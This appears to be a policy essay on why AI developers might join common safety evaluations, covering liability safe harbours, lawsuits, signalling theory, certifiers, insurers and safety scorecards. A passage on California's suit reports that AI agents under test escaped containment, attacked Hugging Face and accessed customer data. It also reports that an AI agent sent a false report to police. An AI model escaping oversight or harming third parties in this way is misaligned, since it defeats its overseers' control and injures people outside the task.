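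The presumption was no longer among the bill's main provisions in January 2026, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The law that Governor Newsom signed in September contains only a short clause about lawsuits. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. The law also does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

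The same invented example shows how much of the incentive disappeared. Without certification, Alder's expected liability is $6 million:

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | Assumed probability of fault | Saving for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | 0 | $6 million |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | 0.3 | $3 million |
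| September 2026, enacted | Audit is relevant evidence | 0.4 | $2 million |

If certification or an audit costs $2.5 million, Alder would pay for it under either earlier version but not under the enacted law.

The enacted clause nearly repeats what the Restatement says about custom. It may still help a developer by making it harder for the other side to argue that an audit is irrelevant. But it refers to the fact that an audit took place, and does not stop an injured person from using what the auditor found. It also does not favour a common evaluation over any other audit. Any practical effect will take time, because the state has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria.

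### The Illinois bill

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A harm counted only if the model caused or materially enabled it, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

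The Illinois bill, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have exempted a developer from liability for such harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a summary of its test results. It could have redacted trade secrets and security details from both.

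A developer with a similar safety protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's models and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. Under this condition, the government could have published more than it has under the existing agreements with CAISI. But it did not have to publish anything or test each company's models in the same way, and the models did not have to pass the tests.

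The bill required a summary of the testing procedures but let developers choose them, which could have discouraged demanding tests. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer could lose its protection if it released a model after a test revealed a catastrophic danger. A developer that chose milder tests would have fewer bad results to explain.

OpenAI had asked California in 2025 to accept the same two routes to compliance. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that the Illinois bill was presented as an OpenAI initiative at a hearing in April 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling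 it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield (quoted in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said that OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the shield being the bill's central provision, though it remains unclear who wrote that part.

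On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without passing it, according to BillTrack50 (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead backed the bill that made annual audits compulsory in Illinois.

### Should tested models have legal protection?

The best argument for a safe harbour is that ordinary law punishes a developer for discovering a problem it cannot fix cheaply. A developer that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to test, and the public learns nothing. Protection could make testing worthwhile for such a developer. It would also give developers a clearer standard than "reasonable care", which a jury defines only after an accident.

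Fathom argued that independent certifiers could update their standards faster than legislators could. It compared them to the private board that sets American accounting standards and to LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. These examples show that private bodies can write widely used standards. But a certificate for AI could become outdated much sooner than one for a building, because a model that is safe one month may be dangerous the next, after an update or once users find a new way to misuse it.

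The main argument against immunity came from the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It said that liability compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to be careful, while immunity weakens that reason and leaves the injured to bear the loss. The committee also criticised how SB 813 would supervise certifiers, because certifiers would audit their own independence from the AI industry and the attorney general could reject their plans but not change them.

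Critics of the Illinois bill objected to how little it demanded. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not usually require proof of intention or recklessness for highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said the bill offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for very weak safety requirements.

A test also covers only some dangers. If Alder passed a cyberattack test and Heron then gave a patient lethal medical advice, passing that test should not protect Alder. Even for a cyberattack, a complete defence would leave the hospital without compensation if the test had missed the weakness.

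Narrower protection could avoid some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided they do not create a gap in liability and auditors follow established best practice. Legislators could also give developers a short repair period. If a test found a flaw in a released model, and the developer reported it promptly and fixed it within, say, 30 days, the test's warning could not be used as grounds for punitive damages for harm during that time. The developer would still have to compensate anyone injured. This would reduce the penalty for finding a flaw without rewarding developers for ignoring it.

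### The suits against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state can use a developer's own tests against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face that July by models being tested. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares, rather than on an ordinary negligence claim for damages. The state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged conduct, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. At that rate, a defendant would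 pay $2.5 million in penalties for a thousand proven violations.

Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. OpenAI may have issued them to act responsibly, but the state is now using them as evidence that the company understood the risk.

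The state also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards during testing and training without adequate containment and monitoring. Testers often remove safeguards to evaluate dangerous capabilities, so a broader ruling against removing them at all would make any common evaluation of those capabilities legally riskier. Developers and testers running a common evaluation would have to agree in advance who was responsible for keeping the models contained.

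The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight but failed to follow its own policies. An independent audit could have checked whether OpenAI followed them. A favourable audit might have helped OpenAI's defence, while a critical one would have given the state better evidence.

The state's allegations and OpenAI's admissions need to be kept apart:

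| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledged this in an August report |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators this |
| OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents | The state alleges this |
| The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI misled the public | The state alleges this |
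| OpenAI broke the law | No court has ruled on this |

OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. It also said that the July incident had not affected its customer data or services. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets on its own platform.

Other plaintiffs are citing incidents that occurred during testing or use. In November four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together under the same California law. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites press reports of several incidents, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups seek court orders, not damages. A developer that ranks well among its rivals has limited protection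 against a suit that treats the whole industry's practices as unlawful.

Different tests are relevant to different lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's parental controls. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. In these cases, a good score on a cyberattack test would be almost useless as a defence, but a common evaluation of how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers could help whichever side the results favoured.

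Investigators are already asking for this kind of evidence. According to *OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*, a group of states led by New York has subpoenaed OpenAI for internal documents on its safety policies for minors and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If OpenAI had taken part in a common evaluation of sycophancy, its results and any internal discussion of them would probably be relevant.

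### Enforcement after disclosure

Investigations began soon after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Alabama announced a subpoena in August. A coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later.

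European regulators may follow. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over hacking incidents both had disclosed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. The Commission would therefore have to decide whether the Act applies before deciding whether either company broke it.

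Although a developer could conclude from this that it should disclose as little as possible, OpenAI could not have kept the July attack secret for long. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Silence would have protected OpenAI only until someone traced the agents back to it.

Secrecy also counts against OpenAI in the California complaint. OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents, while the state alleges more than 80. That gap supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public, although the two figures may not count the same things. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a court accepts these claims, both the information OpenAI disclosed and the information it withheld will have hurt its case.

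This makes partial disclosure a poor legal strategy for a company in a common evaluation. If Alder publishes its three best results and withholds the fourth, a court may see all four and ask why the public saw only three. A protocol that required every participant to publish the same results would prevent the accusation that Alder chose which results to disclose.

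## Trust among buyers, insurers and investors

Customers, like juries, can ask why Alder published three results and withheld a fourth. Suppose a hospital group is choosing a model to handle patient records. It can see what Heron costs and test how well it writes, but it can't easily find out how Heron behaves when someone tries to trick it into revealing those records. If a common evaluation measured this, developers of safer models could win sales. This is the fourth gain in the participation condition, and it depends on what buyers conclude when a developer publishes a good result, a bad result or none.

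### What makes a signal informative

A signal is an action that informs others about quality because it burdens a poor performer more than a good one. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the version in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, employers can see how many years of education people have but not how productive they are, and each year is a greater burden, in money and effort, for one group than for the other. If the burden is smaller for the more productive group, employers can learn something from a diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful.

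An outside audit could work the same way. Suppose the hospital group's contract is worth $10 million to any developer that passes one. Alder already keeps good records, so each week of preparation costs it $0.5 million. A careless rival, Cedar, would have to build its controls from nothing, at $1 million a week. If the audit takes 15 weeks of preparation, Alder spends $7.5 million and passes, while Cedar would need to spend $15 million and so doesn't take it. The hospital group can then trust the certificate. If the audit takes six weeks, both companies pass and buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart. If it takes 25 weeks, neither company takes it. With these figures, only an audit that takes between 10 and 20 weeks separates the two.

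### How silence becomes bad news

A test result can reveal quality directly, which in theory puts pressure on nearly every seller to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the argument to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

Suppose five developers sell models whose quality ranges from 1 to 5. Each developer knows its own model's quality. Buyers know the range but can't tell the models apart, so they pay the average, 3, for each. The developer of the best model can get 5 by publishing a result that buyers can verify. Once it does, buyers know that the silent models are worth only 2.5 on average and pay less for them. That gives the next developer a stronger reason to publish:

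| Models still silent | What buyers pay for each | Next to publish | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | None | – |

In the end, only the worst developer stays silent, and others learn as much from its silence as they would from a published result. This happens without a law requiring anyone to publish. If unravelling worked this well for AI, a common evaluation would need only a credible protocol and one strong developer that volunteered to publish its results.

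This works only if buyers notice which developers are silent, draw the right conclusion and can trust the published results. Publishing must also take little money or effort, since even a small burden could keep the second-worst developer silent. Dranove and Jin list further assumptions, including that buyers agree on a single measure of quality and will pay more for higher quality.

The first condition matters a great deal. Suppose half the buyers assume that any model without published results is average and worth 3, whatever the other developers have published. The developers of the three best models still publish. The other two models are worth 1.5 on average, but they sell for 2.25, halfway between what the careful and careless buyers would pay. The developer of the model worth 2 would now lose 0.25 by publishing, so it stays silent.

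### Where unravelling has failed

Sellers in many markets have withheld information about quality. Before the United States required nutrition labels, many producers of fattier salad dressings did not list the fat content on the bottle. Dranove and Jin describe research by Alan Mathios showing that the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, so buyers had not treated them all as the worst. The fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the law required labels.

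American health insurance plans behaved similarly. Only about half of health maintenance organisations, a common type of plan, voluntarily reported their quality through a national committee. Some that did report told the committee not to publish results under their names. Cost can't have been the main reason for withholding them, because these plans had already gone through the measurement. Plans that allowed publication did better on average, but the two groups' results overlapped.

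Sellers with good results may also decline to disclose them. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. Before each routine inspection, a manager had to decide whether to receive a grade and let the county post it online. The county published the detailed findings and the grading formula either way, so a determined customer could work out a missing grade. These conditions are close to those in the theory, yet Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Of those that did not, 49 per cent would have earned an A.

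Among the restaurants that qualified for an A, those with better inspection histories and customer reviews were less likely to disclose their grade. Bederson and colleagues think this is countersignalling, in which a seller shows confidence by choosing not to prove its quality. A restaurant that customers already trust gains little from displaying a card that mediocre competitors can display too.

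A leading AI developer could reason in the same way. If customers already assume that its models are the safest, a common evaluation can only confirm that belief or damage it. A newcomer has more to gain. According to Dranove and Jin, the conventional view is that good reviews in *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. Unravelling therefore depends on the strongest developer volunteering, but that developer may have the least reason to do so.

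An evaluation can also lower demand for a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. If a test showed that Heron leaks patient records in 2 per cent of attacks and its rivals in 6 per cent, the hospital group might decide to keep patient records away from AI altogether instead of choosing Heron.

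### What a standard card changed in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county acted within weeks, and from January 1998 inspectors issued a standard card with a letter grade. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others left it optional for months.

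Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the grade cards were introduced. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Inspection scores also rose. Inspectors had become somewhat more lenient around the grade boundaries, but violations involving the building itself, which are harder to overlook, fell too.

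The cards had nearly the same effect on hygiene where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary areas may have expected a mandate soon, which may explain part of the effect. Still, they found it remarkable that a standard format alone could be enough to move restaurants from disclosing nothing to potentially full disclosure. Without the card, a homemade poster advertising 92 points would have meant little to a customer who didn't know the scale or the score of the restaurant next door.

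The study's most famous finding, a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. Using the same method, they also found equally large "effects" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, which matter more here because they concern what customers reward.

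The Los Angeles case suggests that AI developers would need to accept a shared protocol, the second degree of acceptance, before they could reach the third. Without a shared protocol, an announcement that Heron stole only 12 files resembles the homemade poster.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that earns its income from fees may prefer to tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

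For example, suppose buyers of the five models believe only the certifier, which charges every developer the same fee. If it publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging 1.5. The developers of the three best models pay, for a total of 4.5, and the other two go uncertified.

Suppose instead that the certifier issues only a badge, which every model except the worst can earn. Models with the badge are worth 3.5 on average and a model without it is worth 1, so a developer will pay up to 2.5 for the badge. The certifier collects 10 from four developers, more than double its earlier income, by hiding the difference between a model worth 2 and a model worth 5. The best developer would prefer exact scores but can't get them from this certifier.

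Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But competition can make published scores less accurate if sellers shop around. Suppose three honest testers each independently score Heron one point too high, exactly right or one point too low, with equal probability. If Alder takes all three tests and publishes only the highest score, that score will be two-thirds of a point too high on average. A common evaluation prevents this only if developers must publish its result whatever other tests they take.

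Existing labels often follow the pattern Lizzeri describes. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, points out that certifiers that issue voluntary pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the actual energy use and expected cost.

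A certifier that checks little can attract untrustworthy companies. Dranove and Jin describe Benjamin Edelman's study of TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy without much checking. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had more use for an easily obtained seal than sites that people already trusted.

### The certificates AI companies already use

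Most of the assurance that business customers can already get from AI companies concerns the company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls over customer data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic provide such reports to business customers.

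AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which wants insurers to use it when setting terms. It combines a review of safeguards with tests of the agent. AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, comes closest to a common evaluation. It sends chatbots thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories and grades each system on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". When MLCommons published its first results in December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models received "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o received "good".

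| Standard | What it checks | What a buyer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks | Whether each company has a certificate, and what it covers |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and customer data | Accountants' reports, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent | Whether each agent has a certificate |
| AILuminate | How often a chatbot gives unsafe answers | Published grades |

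None of them compares frontier models on dangerous capabilities. AILuminate includes prompts about weapons of mass destruction, but it grades the answers a chatbot gives with its usual safeguards in place. Heron could earn the top grade by refusing every dangerous request and still be the most capable of the five at carrying out attacks.

These standards show that developers will pay for outside checks that customers expect, and that customers have come to expect checks on risks to themselves. The hospital group wants to know that Alder won't lose its data, and SOC 2 directly addresses that concern. The group has less reason to ask whether Heron could help a stranger build a weapon.

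### The market case for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose to fill this gap with audits of whole companies. Their auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would examine products on sale and models that the company uses only internally. Because models change quickly, a finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

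The proposal defines four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. The first is the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the earliest examples. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is technically feasible yet.

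Common evaluations could save buyers money. If 1,000 customers each spend $50,000 investigating Heron, they spend $50 million in total, mostly on the same questions. A $2 million audit that satisfied them all would save $48 million. Smaller buyers without AI experts would gain most, since many can't afford to investigate on their own. Some who now hesitate to use AI might become customers.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that buyers now have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones, who can make the same claims at lower cost. An audit would help a careful company stand out when competing for contracts, especially from governments and regulated industries. It would also help the hospital group defend its decision in court, because the group could show that it had relied on a recognised independent assessment.

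This argument is plausible but mostly a prediction, and some of the paper's authors work for organisations that stand to gain from it, including the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. The paper acknowledges that market pressure has limits. Some developers do not prioritise selling to businesses, such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products at all. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues doubt that, without binding rules, customers can enforce safety in a young industry where profits may be years away.

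They add that audits will always cost something. If only responsible developers pay for them, those developers may lose ground while the public remains exposed to the least careful companies. The proposal also focuses on models with private weights, so it covers the open models that many businesses run themselves in much less detail.

Payment raises another problem. Financial auditors have failed badly when most of their income came from a few large clients, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard as warnings. There are so few frontier AI developers that a specialist auditor could hardly avoid depending on a handful of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and research into other ways of paying auditors.

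Even a rigorous audit would give buyers only limited information for comparison. Outsiders would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the company's board would get the full report. A high assurance level means the auditor is confident in the findings, which could be that the model is dangerous.

### Insurers

Insurers have pushed an industry into common testing before. Dranove and Jin recount that in 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical devices for a fee, which gave makers of safer products a way to distinguish themselves. Insurers had a direct interest in the results because they paid for fire damage.

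An insurer that can't distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones may drive the safe ones away. Suppose five developers have expected claims of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million a year, and each will pay up to $1 million above its own expected claims. The insurer charges the average, $3 million. The safest developer will pay at most $2 million, so it leaves. The average for the others rises to $3.5 million, so the second-safest leaves too. The three riskiest remain, each paying $4 million.

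Suppose a common evaluation cost each developer $0.5 million and let the insurer set a separate premium for each one. The safest developer would pay $1.5 million in total for the evaluation and insurance, and the second-safest would pay $2.5 million. Both would buy insurance again. The riskiest would pay more than before, so it would take the test only if the insurer charged untested developers the highest premium or refused to cover them.

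Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are responding to the uncertainty by excluding harm caused by AI from their policies, while others offer specialised cover. Exclusions often need government approval, and insurers with strong market positions may delay deciding whether to exclude AI harm. Until they decide, a company may not know whether its general policy would cover an AI accident, and it has less reason to buy separate cover or to ask its supplier for test results. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle requests for exclusions quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to have explicit cover for AI risks.

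An insurer could also offer cheaper cover to businesses that build on audited models, which the AI Underwriting Company's standard is meant to encourage. The hospital group would then prefer an audited model to save on its premium, even if it never read the audit. This may work more reliably than asking every customer to study test scores.

Brundage and colleagues think insurance will work best for the operational risks of using AI, and less well for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. If a faulty agent occasionally loses individual customers' files, an insurer can collect data on claims and spread the cost. But one flaw in Heron could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and nobody has enough experience of catastrophic misuse to price it. An insurer might therefore ask Alder how often Heron deletes files by mistake, but not ask about biological weapons.

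### Investors

Developers need a lot of outside capital, which gives investors influence. Dranove and Jin report that companies in industries that need more external financing disclose more financial information, and that those with broader disclosure pay less for both debt and equity. If Alder borrowed $10 billion for data centres, an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower would save it $10 million a year, more than the $6 million that a published comparison would cost it in the earlier example. But the research concerns financial information, and lenders may care much less about a model's score on a cyberattack test.

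Anthropic is preparing to go public. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important, so lawyers have good reason to list almost everything that could go wrong. These warnings are useful, but they are a poor signal in Spence's sense, because a careless company can write the same paragraph as easily as a careful one. The law doesn't require either company to attach test results in a form investors could compare.

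A stock market listing could make a developer more cautious about common evaluations. Some studies of bond ratings find that share prices react more strongly to bad news than to good. If Alder's shares would rise by 1 per cent after a strong result and fall by 3 per cent after a weak one, publication would raise its share price on average only if the chance of a strong result were above 75 per cent. Companies also tend to announce bad news late on Fridays, when investors pay less attention. A protocol that fixed the publication date in advance would stop developers from doing this.

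### Do buyers care enough?

The main objection to this argument is that customers choose AI models for their capability and price. Evidence from other markets gives this objection some support. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Jin and Alan Sorensen of quality ratings that the US government published for the health plans available to its retired employees. The ratings led only 0.7 per cent of the retirees to choose a different plan. They were worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over everyone.

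Businesses have more money at stake and employ people to compare suppliers, so they may respond more. But a fully informed buyer can sensibly choose the less safe model. Suppose Heron costs the hospital group $1 million a year and a rival costs $0.8 million. The chance of a serious data leak is 2 per cent with Heron and 5 per cent with the rival. If a leak would cost the hospital group $5 million, the total expected cost is $1.1 million with Heron and $1.05 million with the rival, so the rival is cheaper. If a leak would cost $10 million, the totals are $1.2 million and $1.3 million, so Heron is cheaper.

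This calculation includes only harm to the buyer. If a criminal uses Heron to attack a different hospital, Alder's customers lose nothing. Diners reward restaurants for hygiene because they might fall ill themselves, but an AI company's customers have no such reason to reward a low score for dangerous capabilities. A security firm that wants to find weaknesses in its own network may even prefer a high score, because it would buy Heron mainly for its skill at breaking in. Buyers then disagree about whether a high score is good, so unravelling no longer works.

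Commercial demand is therefore more likely to support common evaluations of reliability, privacy and resistance to manipulation than evaluations of how much a model could help an attacker. Developers might also neglect whatever the evaluations leave out. Research by Susan Lu, cited by Dranove and Jin, found that after the United States began publishing certain quality measures for nursing homes, the homes did not improve significantly on those measures and got worse on others.

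Governments could partly offset this weakness, since they are large customers and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. This does not yet seem to be normal practice, since the Pentagon made deals in 2026 with companies that had no announced testing agreement with CAISI.

A purchasing rule could change a developer's decision even if it covered only a small part of the market. American hospitals seek accreditation partly because many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without it, so patients don't have to compare certificates themselves. In the earlier example, Alder refused to publish because the benefits came to $4 million and the costs to $6 million. If customers worth more than $2 million to Alder would buy only models with a published result, whatever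 the score, Alder would take part. If they also insisted on a good score, Alder would first have to estimate its chance of getting one.

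## Standing in policy debates

The last gain in the participation condition is better standing in policy debates. A developer has standing when officials, experts and the press see it as a proper participant in setting the rules. The hospital group has little reason to pay for a test of whether Heron could help someone attack a different hospital, but legislators care about that risk, and they decide whose advice to take when they write rules.

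Sociologists call this kind of standing legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A committee may welcome Alder because Alder's engineers can explain things the committee's own staff can't. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, so the committee has to think Alder behaves as a responsible company should. Cognitive legitimacy means that people take an organisation for granted. If committees have always invited the largest developers, nobody questions Alder's invitation.

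A common evaluation would mainly give Alder moral legitimacy, because it would be submitting to the same rules as its rivals. A company that is already invited into policy debates because it is useful, or out of habit, may not need that legitimacy.

### What legitimacy can bring

Standing is easy to confuse with buyers' trust and with forestalling. The difference lies in the audience and in what it can grant:

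| Motive | Audience | What the audience can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among buyers | Customers, insurers and investors | Contracts, cheaper cover and capital |
| Forestalling | Legislators, and citizens who might press them | No law, or a weaker one |
| Standing | Legislators, officials, experts and the press | A say in what the rules contain |

Forestalling works best for Alder if no law passes. Standing is still useful if a strict law passes, because Alder may have helped write the law and can use its standing again when the next bill comes up.

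Suppose Congress is choosing between two testing protocols, one of which would cost Alder $20 million more than the other. If better standing raises the chance that Congress chooses the cheaper protocol from 20 to 35 per cent, the improvement is worth $3 million to Alder. That would more than cover the $2 million shortfall that kept Alder from publishing its results in the earlier example.

### Do people distrust developers?

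The argument that a common evaluation brings standing has three premises:

1. The public and officials distrust what developers say about safety.
2. Outside tests make those statements easier to believe.
3. Developers that people believe get more say over the rules.

There is good evidence that the public is worried about AI, including a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Rugaber and colleagues describe that month's White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, and report opposition to data centres from both parties. The November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to a headline in the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which is published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that itself campaigns on AI risk.

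However, someone can fear AI and still believe what Alder publishes about Heron, and some people oppose data centres because they worry about their own electricity bills.

Officials are more divided than the public. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, President Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". An administration that credits the companies with policing themselves isn't asking for proof, so the first premise is weakest for the officials with the most power over federal rules.

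### Two public scorecards

If outside comparison makes developers more believable, they should be trying to do well in existing comparisons. Two scorecards have run long enough to check whether they are.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathers evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades. The evidence includes scores on some published safety benchmarks, but most of it concerns company practices, so the index is not a common evaluation. In a two-page summary, the institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure".

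| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one improved and four got worse. Part of the decline may come from two new indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, which gave the panel more to criticise. But the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding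 before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

Meta's record is the best evidence that reputational pressure works. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reports that Meta failed the first edition of the Institute's assessment in 2024. By 2026 Meta had climbed to fourth place, having published a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. Meta may therefore have been preparing for the law rather than trying to satisfy the assessment panel.

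Companies' willingness to answer questions has held up somewhat better, though a company that no longer minds a bad grade can stop answering. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the winter edition was the first in which five leading companies took part in the survey. Five answered again in 2026, but xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not.

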